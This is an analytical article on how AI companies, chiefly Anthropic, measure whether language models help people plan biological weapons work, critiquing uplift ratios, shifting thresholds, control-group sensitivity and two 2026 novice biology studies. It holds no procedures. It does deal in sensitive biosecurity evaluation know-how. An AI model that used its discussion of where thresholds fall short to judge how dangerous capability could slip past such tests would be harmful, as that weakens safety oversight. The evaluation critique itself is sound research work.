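| Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 38 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that a "total uplift" of at least 5x, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. A total uplift of 2.8x or less would keep the risk acceptable. Both new models were below 2.8x, though Opus 4 was only narrowly so.

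### Why the 5x threshold was out of reach

The calculations in this subsection and the next use Anthropic's published scores but were not made by Anthropic. They assume that no plan can score more than 100%.

When the control group averages 25%, a group that wrote perfect plans would reach 4x the control group's score. Reaching 5x would take a score of 125%. The 2.8x threshold is attainable, since it corresponds to a score of 70%, 45 points above the control group. Opus 4 was 7 points short of the threshold.

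In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025), who work with the research organisation Epoch AI, noticed the same problem and asked whether the 5x threshold implied a score of 125%. Anthropic did not state the range of scores, so they allow that this might make sense if scores could exceed 100%. However, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card suggests an ordinary percentage scale, because in it Anthropic called 91% a "high score" and took an average of 80% to indicate dangerous capabilities.

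Anthropic did not define "raw uplift" either, and left the wording unchanged in a later version of the Claude 4 card. The term most naturally means the difference between the two scores. Ho and Berg suggest that it could also mean the difference divided by the score with the model, although they find this less natural. The 0.8 could also be the 80% average score from the earlier card. In the table, s₀ is the control group's score and s₁ is the score with the model.

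| Possible meaning of "raw uplift" | Value for Opus 4 | Highest possible value when s₀ is 25% | Score needed to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ − s₀ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 105% |
| (s₁ − s₀) / s₁ | 0.60 | 0.75 | 125% |
| s₁ | 0.63 | 1 | 80% |

Ho and Berg's formula has the advantage that 0.8 corresponds exactly to 5x at any baseline. But this makes 0.8 the same threshold as 5x, and equally unattainable. Only the third reading gives a threshold that a model could cross, at a ratio of 3.2.

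According to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, the 5x figure came from Anthropic's threat modelling, which had suggested it for a "real-world" trial that would also test practical skills, access to materials and persistence. Few novices would succeed at such a trial without help, so a fivefold increase would be possible. A ratio also suits real attacks, whose absolute probabilities nobody knows. Anthropic then used a similar threshold for written plans and called this conservative because written plans are a much weaker test than real attempts.

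That reasoning holds if the score ratio is at least as large as the ratio of real successes, but the score ratio could be much smaller. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and a person's score is their chance of getting each step right. A score of 25% gives about a 0.1% chance of completing all five, and a score of 63% gives about a 10% chance, so a 2.5-fold rise in score raises the chance of success about a hundredfold. If one of the steps is beyond everyone, with or without the model, the scores could still be 25% and 63%, but neither group would have any chance of success. Anthropic says it isn't sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into the real world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model.

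The 38-point difference has the same limitation, because it is in points on a rubric and not in probability of success.

### How much the result depends on the control group

A small change in the control group's score affects the ratio much more than the difference. The next table keeps Opus 4's score at 63% and moves the control group's average to either end of its stated margin.

| Control score | Difference, points | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
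|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 51 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| 25% | 38 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 38% | 25 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The difference doubles from the bottom row to the top, while the ratio more than triples. The same performance by the Opus 4 group would exceed the threshold for significant additional risk if the control group scored 12%, but would be well within the acceptable range if the control group scored 38%.

The last column also shows that if the control group averaged more than about 36%, even perfect plans would have a ratio below 2.8, so the trial would rate any model acceptable. More knowledgeable participants or more generous marking could raise the average that far. A threshold of 45 points, equivalent to 2.8x at the actual baseline, could still be reached as long as the control group averaged no more than 55%.

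Anthropic doesn't define "±" in its description of the trial, so it is unclear how seriously to take these ranges. If 13% is a confidence interval for the average, the table shows the real uncertainty in the control score. If it is a standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual scores, the average is less uncertain, with a standard error of about 4 points in a group of nine. Moving the control score by one standard error in either direction would put the ratio for Opus 4 between about 2.1 and 3.0, a range that still includes 2.8.

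How the margin is interpreted matters more for Sonnet 4. Its ratio would rise from 1.7 to 3.5 with a control score of 12%, but only to about 2.0 with a control score one standard error below 25%. The trial therefore gives good grounds for considering Sonnet 4 acceptable, but only under the interpretation that produces the lower ratio. Anthropic notes that it tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model.

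### Plans with critical failures

All participants in the Claude 4 trial had critical failures, which are errors that would probably make a whole plan fail. If success were defined as a plan without such an error, the success rate would have been zero in every group, so the risk ratio would be undefined and the risk difference would be zero.

That zero offers limited reassurance because the groups were so small. If 26% of people could write a workable plan with Opus 4, there would still be a 5% chance that nobody in a group of ten would do so. In a group of eight, the chance would be the same with a success rate of 31%. A trial this size therefore can't exclude a success rate of one in four, which would be very serious for a model available to millions of people.

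Scores and error counts can show progress before anyone succeeds. Anthropic's September 2025 post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* reports that participants using Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, made "substantially fewer critical failures" than the control group. The post contrasts this with a 2023 experiment that found no significant difference between plans made with and without language models. Fewer fatal errors are a warning about later models, even though a plan with one may be as useless as a plan with six.

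### The new rubric

Deloitte updated its rubric between the two trials. The Claude 4 card gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift as 1.53x under the new rubric, down from about 2.1x under the old one. Without this regrading, Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70x would have looked like a decline from its predecessor's.

The ratio of 1.53 could have come from several pairs of scores. If the control group had averaged 25% under the new rubric, the group with the model would have averaged about 38%, a difference of 13 points. If the group with the model had stayed at 50%, the control group would have averaged about 33%, a difference of 17 points. Either difference is well below the original 26 to 30 points, so the change of rubric reduced the measured effect in both relative and absolute terms.

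Anthropic kept the thresholds of 2.8x and 5x even though the new rubric had reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio by more than a quarter. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5x, above the acceptable range. The change might not have been proportional, since a rubric may treat strong and weak plans differently. But a threshold for a score ratio keeps its meaning only while the grading stays the same, and the threat analysis behind 2.8x concerned real attempts, which do not depend on Deloitte's rubric.

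### Why Anthropic applied stronger safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic released Opus 4 with these protections and Sonnet 4 without them, although both ratios were below 2.8x.

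When Anthropic announced the protections, it explained that its policy requires the higher standard both when a model reaches the threshold and when Anthropic has not yet established that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Opus 4's 2.53x was close enough to 2.8x that Anthropic felt unable to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was sensible, given how much the ratio depends on the control group. Under a strict reading of the threshold, a 7-point gap on a rubric, in a trial with 8–10 people per group, would have determined whether ASL-3 applied.

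The trial was also only part of the evidence. On two long automated virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score of 80% would indicate ASL-3 capabilities and that it could rule them out below 50%. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, compared with 55% and 63.5% for Sonnet 4. Outside experts who probed Opus 4 reported substantially greater risk in parts of the process. But Opus 4 outperformed experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the threshold of 27.

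Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that, after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had established the need. It wanted to have the protections ready before they became necessary and to get practice in improving them. It also reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The 2.53x figure therefore supported a decision that Anthropic had largely made in advance.

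An estimate of expected harm would have been a better basis for that decision than either the ratio or the difference in scores. The protections used extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions, but the trial measured none of the factors needed to estimate how much harm the protections would prevent.

### What companies had published by mid-2025

Anthropic published the average scores, their margins and the ratios, so outsiders could do all the calculations above. Had it published only "2.53x", nobody could have noticed that 5x was unattainable. Public accounts of the trial contained less detail. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, described performance with Opus 4 as "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models, a phrase that gives neither the ratio nor the difference.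 The September post describes the scores as "much higher" and mentions the fall in critical failures, but its text omits that every participant still had at least one.

Few other companies had published a comparable trial. Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI developers in June 2025 and found that only Anthropic explicitly reported such trials for its current leading models, though OpenAI had run its GPT-4 study. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven companies and likewise credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Ho and Berg also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given clear risk thresholds for any of their individual biological evaluations. Anthropic had published its thresholds, which was partly why they were open to criticism.

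Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology trial but no weapons-acquisition trial, so readers cannot compare the 2.53x figure with results for later models. Anthropic's public conclusions became stronger. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had concluded from its tests that its newer model Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift".

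## Anthropic's virology protocol trials and their changing thresholds

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, describes a more demanding trial than the weapons-acquisition one. Participants with PhD-level expertise had to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. One group used Claude with its safeguards removed, while a control group had only the internet. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric.

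Anthropic used the results to help judge whether the model had reached CBRN-4, the next threshold above the one that triggers ASL-3. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic ran the trial again for two later models, but by then it had changed which result would count as a warning.

### A ratio of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered that it would treat either of two results as an important signal of increasing capability. The group with Claude would have to average more than twice the control group's score, or average fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The group with Opus 4.5 scored an average of 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 1.97 times the control group's score, and averaged 5.8 critical failures.

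Anthropic published the scores, ratios and failure counts in this table, and the other columns are calculated from them. Dividing each score by its ratio gives the control group's average.

| Model | Score with the model | Ratio | Control score | Difference | Share of the control group's missing points gained | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 14% | 9.57 |
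| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 31% | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 50% | 5.8 |

The rate of progress looks different in each column. The ratio rose by 0.50 between the first two models and by only 0.15 between the last two, which makes improvement look nearly stalled. The difference rose by a little over 0.1 each time. Critical failures fell by 1.2 and then by 2.6, which suggests that improvement was speeding up.

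Much of this disagreement comes from the control groups. Both groups had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial but only two in the Opus 4 trial, which Anthropic gives as the reason the later control group scored higher. Dividing the Opus 4.5 group's score by the older control score of 0.27 would have given a ratio of about 2.4x, well over the threshold, but it would also have credited Claude with whatever people gained from the two extra days. Anthropic was right to divide by the score of the trial's own control group, which had the same amount of time as the group with Claude.

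Even so, ratios from trials of different lengths are hard to compare. If two more days had added the same 0.07 to both groups' scores in the Opus 4 trial, the ratio would have fallen from 1.82 to about 1.66, although Claude would have helped just as much. The longer trial also raised the score needed to reach 2x from 0.55 to 0.68.

Opus 4.5 missed that threshold by about 0.01 on the scoring scale. Ten people used the model and eleven were in the control group, according to Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos Preview. If one of those eleven had scored about 0.06 lower, the ratio would have reached 2. The failure count was further from its limit.

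Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised the narrow margin. He pointed out that the case for placing Opus 4.5 below CBRN-4 seemed to depend mostly on this one written exercise, and that nobody outside Anthropic could tell how far to trust it. He still thought the model was very probably below the threshold, but largely because he assumed it was not a great leap from earlier models. He would have been much less sure from the card alone, and he wanted outsiders to review the biology evaluations.

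The criticism of the margin is fair, since a trial of 21 people can't distinguish a true ratio of 1.97 from one of 2.1. Anthropic partly conceded this, writing that the evidence against CBRN-4 was "less clear" than it would like. It blamed this largely on its limited understanding of what state programmes need, and it had little access to the relevant information. Elsewhere in the same card, however, Anthropic judged current models to be "significantly far away" from CBRN-4. In the equivalent passage three months later, it wrote only that they were "short of" it.

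Exceeding the 2x limit would not have shown that anyone could make the virus. Anthropic called both of its limits highly conservative, because one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol and success on paper may not reliably predict success in a laboratory.

### The new limit of 1.8 critical failures

When Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had largely saturated the automated tests for CBRN-4, so they could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on uplift trials and expert probing of the model. For the virology trial, it set a single limit, an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, which is 10% of the 18 rather than the previous 25%. After consulting experts, Anthropic decided that this limit better represented the bottlenecks people face when they turn a complex protocol into physical work. The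 card mentions the old limit of 4.5 but not the 2x test.

A count of critical failures is more closely related to whether a protocol would work than a ratio of scores is, and unlike the ratio, it doesn't depend on the average of a small control group. But without the control group's count, it doesn't show what the model contributed. If experts averaged 1.5 failures with only the internet, a model that gave no help would cross the limit. The text of the cards gives average failure counts only for protocols made with Claude.

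A simple calculation shows roughly how much stricter the new limit is. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 4.5 failures per protocol would mean that about 0.6% of protocols had none, while an average of 1.8 would raise that share to about 15%. Real failures probably cluster in the hardest steps, so these percentages are only illustrative. But they suggest that the old limit would trigger a warning while workable protocols were still rare, and that the new one might not trigger a warning until about one expert in seven could write a workable protocol.

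Anthropic's reason for the change makes sense if the threshold is meant to show when a model has become dangerous. But the old threshold was meant to signal increasing capability before that point. Anthropic could have kept 4.5 as an early warning and added 1.8 as a more serious one.

The choice of threshold made no difference to Opus 4.6. The group using that model averaged 6.6 critical failures, above both limits, and scored 0.52. The text gives no ratio for this trial. If the control group scored between 0.27 and 0.34, as in the earlier trials, the ratio was between 1.5 and 1.9, so the model would probably have stayed below 2x as well.

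The same card changes the Opus 4.5 score from 0.668 to 0.61 and its critical failures from 5.8 to 5.6, without explaining why. The Opus 4 figures are unchanged apart from rounding. Harsher marking alone wouldn't explain the revision, because the score and the number of failures both fell. If the control score stayed at 0.34, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would now be 1.8. The original score was 0.01 below the threshold, and the revision lowered it by about six times that amount.

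People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, which is also odd because Anthropic called the newer model its strongest in biology. Anthropic suggests that trial conditions may explain some of the difference, because the Opus 4.6 groups had three days and the Opus 4.5 groups had four. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview card specifies 16 hours for everyone in both trials, so the fourth day may not have added any working time. Only ten people used each model, so differences between participants could easily have produced one extra failure.

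### The creative biology trial

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could help researchers with a strong background in molecular biology perform at the level of world-class experts. Twenty people with PhDs in the subject had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows. Some used Claude and the others had only the internet. Several experts graded each report independently.

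Anthropic decided in advance that a warning would require both a significant difference between the groups and full success by at least some participants. People with Claude scored about twice as high as the control group, and more of their reports received high scores. But the experts did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. The groups using Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 did not differ significantly.

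The "about 2x" in this trial is as high as the level that would have been a warning in the virology trial three months earlier. Readers who saw only that figure might conclude that Claude had made novel biology much easier, even though nobody succeeded. But reporting only the lack of successes would hide a large improvement in the quality of the plans. Anthropic's two-part condition takes both results into account, though the text omits the two groups' average scores, so the improvement in points is unclear. As in the Opus 4 trial, the groups were too small for a lack of successes to be very reassuring.

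### Mythos Preview falls between the two limits

Anthropic published its card for Mythos Preview in April 2026. It limited access to selected partners, largely because of the model's hacking abilities. The virology trial compared twelve people using Mythos Preview with ten using Opus 4.6 and a control group of six. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols as an agent, without a human participant. The table uses the revised figure for Opus 4.5.

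| Who wrote the protocols | Average critical failures | Below 4.5 | Below 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | No | No |
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | No | No |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | No | No |
| People with Mythos Preview | 4.3 | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview alone | 4.0 | Yes | No |

Mythos Preview was the first of these models to cross the limit that Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5, but its card lists only the new limit, so readers would have to check the older cards to notice. Anthropic probably did not choose the new limit to accommodate this result, because it published the change in early February, before staff first had general access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February.

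Crossing the old limit might not have changed Anthropic's decisions anyway. In February it had adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic had once used the virology trial to test for the higher threshold, but now counted it as evidence about known weapons because the protocol was already public. The trial therefore had little bearing on the higher threshold, and Anthropic was already applying the CB-1 protections to Mythos Preview.

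The card gives more detail than its predecessors on how results varied within the groups. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best one written with Opus 4.6, although the average had improved a good deal. All but two participants had at least four critical failures. The best result may matter more than the average for an attack that needs only one workable protocol.

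An average can also hide a success. If nine people made three critical failures each and a tenth made none, the average would be 2.7, which is above the limit of 1.8. The result would not trigger a warning, even though one person had written a protocol with no critical failures. Reporting the number of such protocols alongside the average would reveal these successes.

The protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone had three to five critical failures, and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those that people wrote with it. Five attempts are too few for a precise comparison, but biologists with PhDs don't seem to have added much to what the model could do alone. If so, the trial mainly measured the model's own ability. People with less training might then do almost as well by handing the whole task to the model, but a trial with experts cannot establish this.

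Anthropic also asked ten PhD-level biologists to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with help from Mythos Preview. A single plan would have triggered a warning if graders judged that the model had substantially improved it and that someone could credibly carry it out. The result also had to be distinguishable from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard. The description mentions no control group, so "uplift" here means the graders' opinion of how much the model had helped, not a measured difference between people with and without it.

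### Expert ratings against described levels

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to develop weapons scenarios with the model and rate the result on two scales. Each level has a written description, summarised here.

| Rating | Uplift | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search | Critical gaps or basic errors in several steps |
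| 1 | Comparable to a junior specialist with 1–2 years of experience | Plausible outline, but needs substantial outside expertise |
| 2 | Saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields | Usable for most steps, with only narrow gaps |
| 3 | Comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist | Credible from start to finish |
| 4 | Rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert | – |

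Anthropic would treat a median uplift rating of 2 or more as a meaningful signal that a model had reached CB-1. It would treat ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and at least three experts, as a signal for CB-2. Mythos Preview's median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and none gave it a 4.

Anthropic bases these thresholds mainly on uplift because experts can devise credible plans without a model. A high feasibility rating might reflect the expert's knowledge more than Claude's. The trial with ten biologists supports this interpretation, since every plan by people without weapons expertise had at least one critical shortcoming, while the specialists consistently produced largely feasible plans.

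Ratings of this kind avoid several problems with ratios. A reader can look up what a 2 means, and a small control group can't distort the rating. But the numbers only show the order of the levels. A rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much help as a rating of 2, and the step from 3 to 4 may be much larger than the step from 0 to 1. A median suits this scale better than an average, although it can hide disagreement.

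Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two levels of safeguards, stronger on Fable for general release and looser on Mythos for vetted users. Anthropic reports that two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third rated it a 0, no more useful than a textbook. The median rating is 3. The 0 could mean that the model fails badly on some chemical scenarios or that this expert used it differently.

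The scale is also too coarse to show gradual progress, since a model could improve considerably within one level before the median changed. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift rating of 2, the same as Mythos Preview five months earlier. Those who had also tested Mythos 5, its immediate predecessor, rated Mythos 5.1 as equal or worse, although Anthropic describes modest gains in capability.

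An expert's rating depends on what that expert already knows. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helped most where the user knew least, but one of them warned that people may simply be worse at noticing errors outside their own field. Experience with Mythos 5.1 gives some support to that warning, since users who knew how to challenge its recommendations tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't tended to carry them forward. A novice might gain more than an expert from the same correct advice but also lose more from the mistakes, and the ratings can't show which effect is larger.

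The September card does not list the virology protocol trial among its biology evaluations, so readers cannot tell whether people using Mythos 5.1 would average fewer critical failures than the 4.3 recorded with Mythos Preview, or few enough to cross the limit of 1.8. The expert ratings cannot replace the trial's failure counts, because a plan rated 2 for feasibility could have one fatal error or several.

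One of the new exercises compared specialists with generalists. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those two scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

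Anthropic concludes that the model largely closed the gap in expertise between generalists and specialists for this task. That is plausible but uncertain, because every team had the model. Without it, the generalists might have done much worse than the specialists, or nearly as well. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without Claude, but nobody tested this. A few teams working without the model would have provided a baseline.

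Anthropic also changed the wording of CB-2. In April, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced, expert-backed teams to develop novel weapons. Anthropic admitted that, read literally, many existing models already met this threshold because they made such teams more productive. By September, to meet it, a model had to replace the scarce specialists whose absence is currently the main barrier to such weapons. The new wording describes what a well-resourced team could do with the model, so it doesn't depend on how much improvement counts as significant. But a model could greatly speed up a team that already has those specialists and still be below the threshold.

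Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because the model produced few novel ideas and made mistakes that only people with significant expertise could catch. It still restricted access to the model's more advanced biology capabilities, as it had with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the next release, in which Fable has strong biology safeguards and biomedical researchers can apply for access to Mythos.

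## Novice biology studies of 2026, on paper and in the laboratory

Anthropic's virology trials recruited people with PhDs and graded what they wrote. Two studies from February 2026 recruited novices. One gave them biology problems at a computer, and the other gave them eight weeks to do laboratory work. Both studies offered some novices many of the same AI models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, but their headline results look contradictory. In the first study, novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without them. In the second, slightly fewer novices completed the work with models than without them.

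### The computer-based study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of problems. Ten participants, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology, worked through the six written sets over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models.

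The abstract says "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The body repeats the claim but labels the interval an "odds-ratio confidence interval", and adds that access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Those percentages fit an odds ratio. A rise from 4.8% to 17.3%, for example, has an odds ratio of about 4.15 and a risk ratio of 3.6, whereas multiplying 5% by 4.16 gives 21%. The risk ratio from the published round figures is 3.4. Most readers will take "4.16× more accurate" as a risk ratio, so the abstract overstates the multiple by about a fifth.

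The absolute gain was about 12 percentage points. With the baseline held at 5%, the ends of the interval are accuracies of 12% and 27%, or gains of 7 and 22 points. Even the lower gain is substantial. But novices with models still got 83% of problems wrong, which readers could not infer from the multiple alone. Their failure rate had fallen from 95%, a relative drop of only an eighth.

The marking helps explain the low baseline. In three of the written sets, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list, and a partly correct answer earned nothing. Suppose a list has five statements and a model raises a novice's chance of judging each one correctly from 60% to 80%, a ratio of 1.3. The chance of getting all five right then rises from 8% to 33%, a ratio of 4.2. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and participants with models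 did better on that measure too.

The next table shows three of the tests. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a point is 0.01. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Without models | With models | Ratio | Difference, points | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 | 22.6 | 19.6 |
| Knowledge of human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 | 30.9 | 9.6 |
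| Coding task ("Fragment") | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 | 61.1 | 6.0 |

The virology test has the largest ratio but the smallest difference. Models added nearly three times as many points on the coding task as on the virology test, but the ratio is lower because the control group had a higher baseline. Zhang and colleagues switch between these measures without saying so. Their introduction calls the fourfold rise on the pathogen test "the most extreme case", though both of the other ratios are larger. Later they say the coding task had the largest difference, which is correct when measured in points.

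The coding result is also the least certain of the three, because only about 15 people attempted each coding task. If graders marked the task as pass or fail, the two averages would fit one success among six people in the control group and seven among nine in the other group. In that case, one more success in the control group would have halved the ratio to 2.3.

Models did not help on every task. On another coding task, nobody in either group scored. On a long virology design problem, people without models averaged 0.582 and people with them 0.534, a gap that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect models did not help here because all the human participants were given the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, the uplift on other tests partly reflects how hard it is for a novice to find the right source, and it would have been much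 smaller if the control group had already had that source. The participants' version of the virology problem also left out a required instruction.

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, including virology troubleshooting, where experts averaged 0.222. The comparison favors the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question while experts had 15 to 30 minutes. Models working alone often scored higher than novices with models. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices with models averaged 0.253 and experts 0.325. A novice who copied that model's answers would have scored nearly twice the novice average. The measured uplift therefore depends on how these people used the models, and could rise even if the models did not improve.

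The abstract also gives the absolute figure that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. According to the body of the paper, however, these were the people with models who gave no indication of such difficulty in their comments, so some of them may have had trouble and not mentioned it.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. The control group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Both groups worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Nobody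 taught them any techniques or told them which materials to use.

The five tasks were pipetting, growing human cells, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three represent the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and Hong and colleagues had registered completion of all three as the trial's main outcome. Staff assessed the samples without knowing who had used a model.

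The differences and ratios in this table come from Hong and colleagues. Most of the counts were calculated from those figures and the group sizes.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Risk difference, points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
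| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The two measures again rank the tasks differently. RNA measurement has the largest ratio, but only three more people succeeded at it with models than without, compared with eleven more for cell culture.

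Cell culture also has the strongest evidence of a benefit. The median time to success was 31 days with models and 45 without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference of 17 percentage points. However, that analysis excludes everyone who gave up early, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks.

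In the conversation logs for molecular cloning, models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which may explain why they didn't help. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the trial cannot say whether models helped or hindered. It can still exclude some possibilities. In relative terms, the interval runs from a cut to about a quarter of the control group's rate up to a 2.6-fold increase. In absolute terms, it excludes an increase of more than about 7 percentage points. (The limits don't convert into each other at the 6.6% baseline, because the baseline is itself uncertain.)

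The upper limit on the absolute difference is far below what experts had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference of 21.6 points and a ratio of 2.1. Biologists and experienced forecasters surveyed before the results predicted 12% and 27%, a difference of 15 points and a ratio of 2.25. The trial's results rule out both differences but neither ratio. Everyone had overestimated how many novices would succeed without help, so a model could still double the rate as predicted and add only 6 or 7 points.

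A limit of 7 percentage points is fairly tight for judging how much one novice gains, but it is less reassuring for a model that millions of people can use. It allows up to seven more successes in every hundred attempts, which would be alarming if the work were a real attack. The trial also had only about a 36% chance, by the team's calculation, of detecting a moderate effect (an odds ratio of 2, or a rise from 6.6% to about 12%).

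The upper limit of 2.62 is below both thresholds, 2.8x and 5x, that Anthropic used for its weapons-planning trial. However, Hong and colleagues provided the equipment and materials, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants also used mid-2025 models, which newer models have since surpassed.

### A modest average effect

After the trial, Hong and colleagues decided to combine all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible effects and narrows it using the results. For a "typical" task, it estimates a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62. It estimates an 85.5% probability that AI models help at all. For the core sequence, the estimated risk ratio is 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35.

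The absolute gain implied by a ratio of 1.42 depends on the baseline. It would be about 3 percentage points for RNA measurement, where the baseline is 6.6%, and about 23 for cell culture, where the baseline is 55%. For pipetting, the same ratio would give an impossible success rate of 110%.

The upper limit of 2.62 applies to a typical task, and the effect on a whole project could exceed it. If a project had three independent tasks and a model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the chance of completing all three would be 2.9 times as high. The table's upper limit for the core sequence is also 2.62, but it comes from a different calculation.

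Counting only completed tasks misses people who got further without finishing. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger proportion of people with models than without them reached each step except the last one in molecular cloning. A second Bayesian analysis puts the probability that models helped people advance at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Like the fall in critical failures in Anthropic's trials, this could be an early sign of an effect that completion rates don't yet show. It could also mean that models are good at getting people started and less useful afterwards.

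The trial measured the effect of access to models, and some participants who had access barely used them. Their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. In the group with access, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph would have let a model comment on their cells or equipment. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

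### Why the two studies disagree

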